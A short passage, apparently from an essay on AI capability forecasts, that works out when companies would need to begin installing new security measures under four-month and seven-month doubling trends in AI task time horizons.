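The date still affects when a company has to start. With a four-month doubling time from May 2026, the 80% horizon reaches 32 hours in June 2027. With a seven-month doubling time, it gets there in April 2028. If new security takes a year to install, work should have begun in June 2026 on the faster trend and can wait until April 2027 on the slower one. A company still waiting in December 2026 for a panel to certify the faster trend would be six months late if that trend held.
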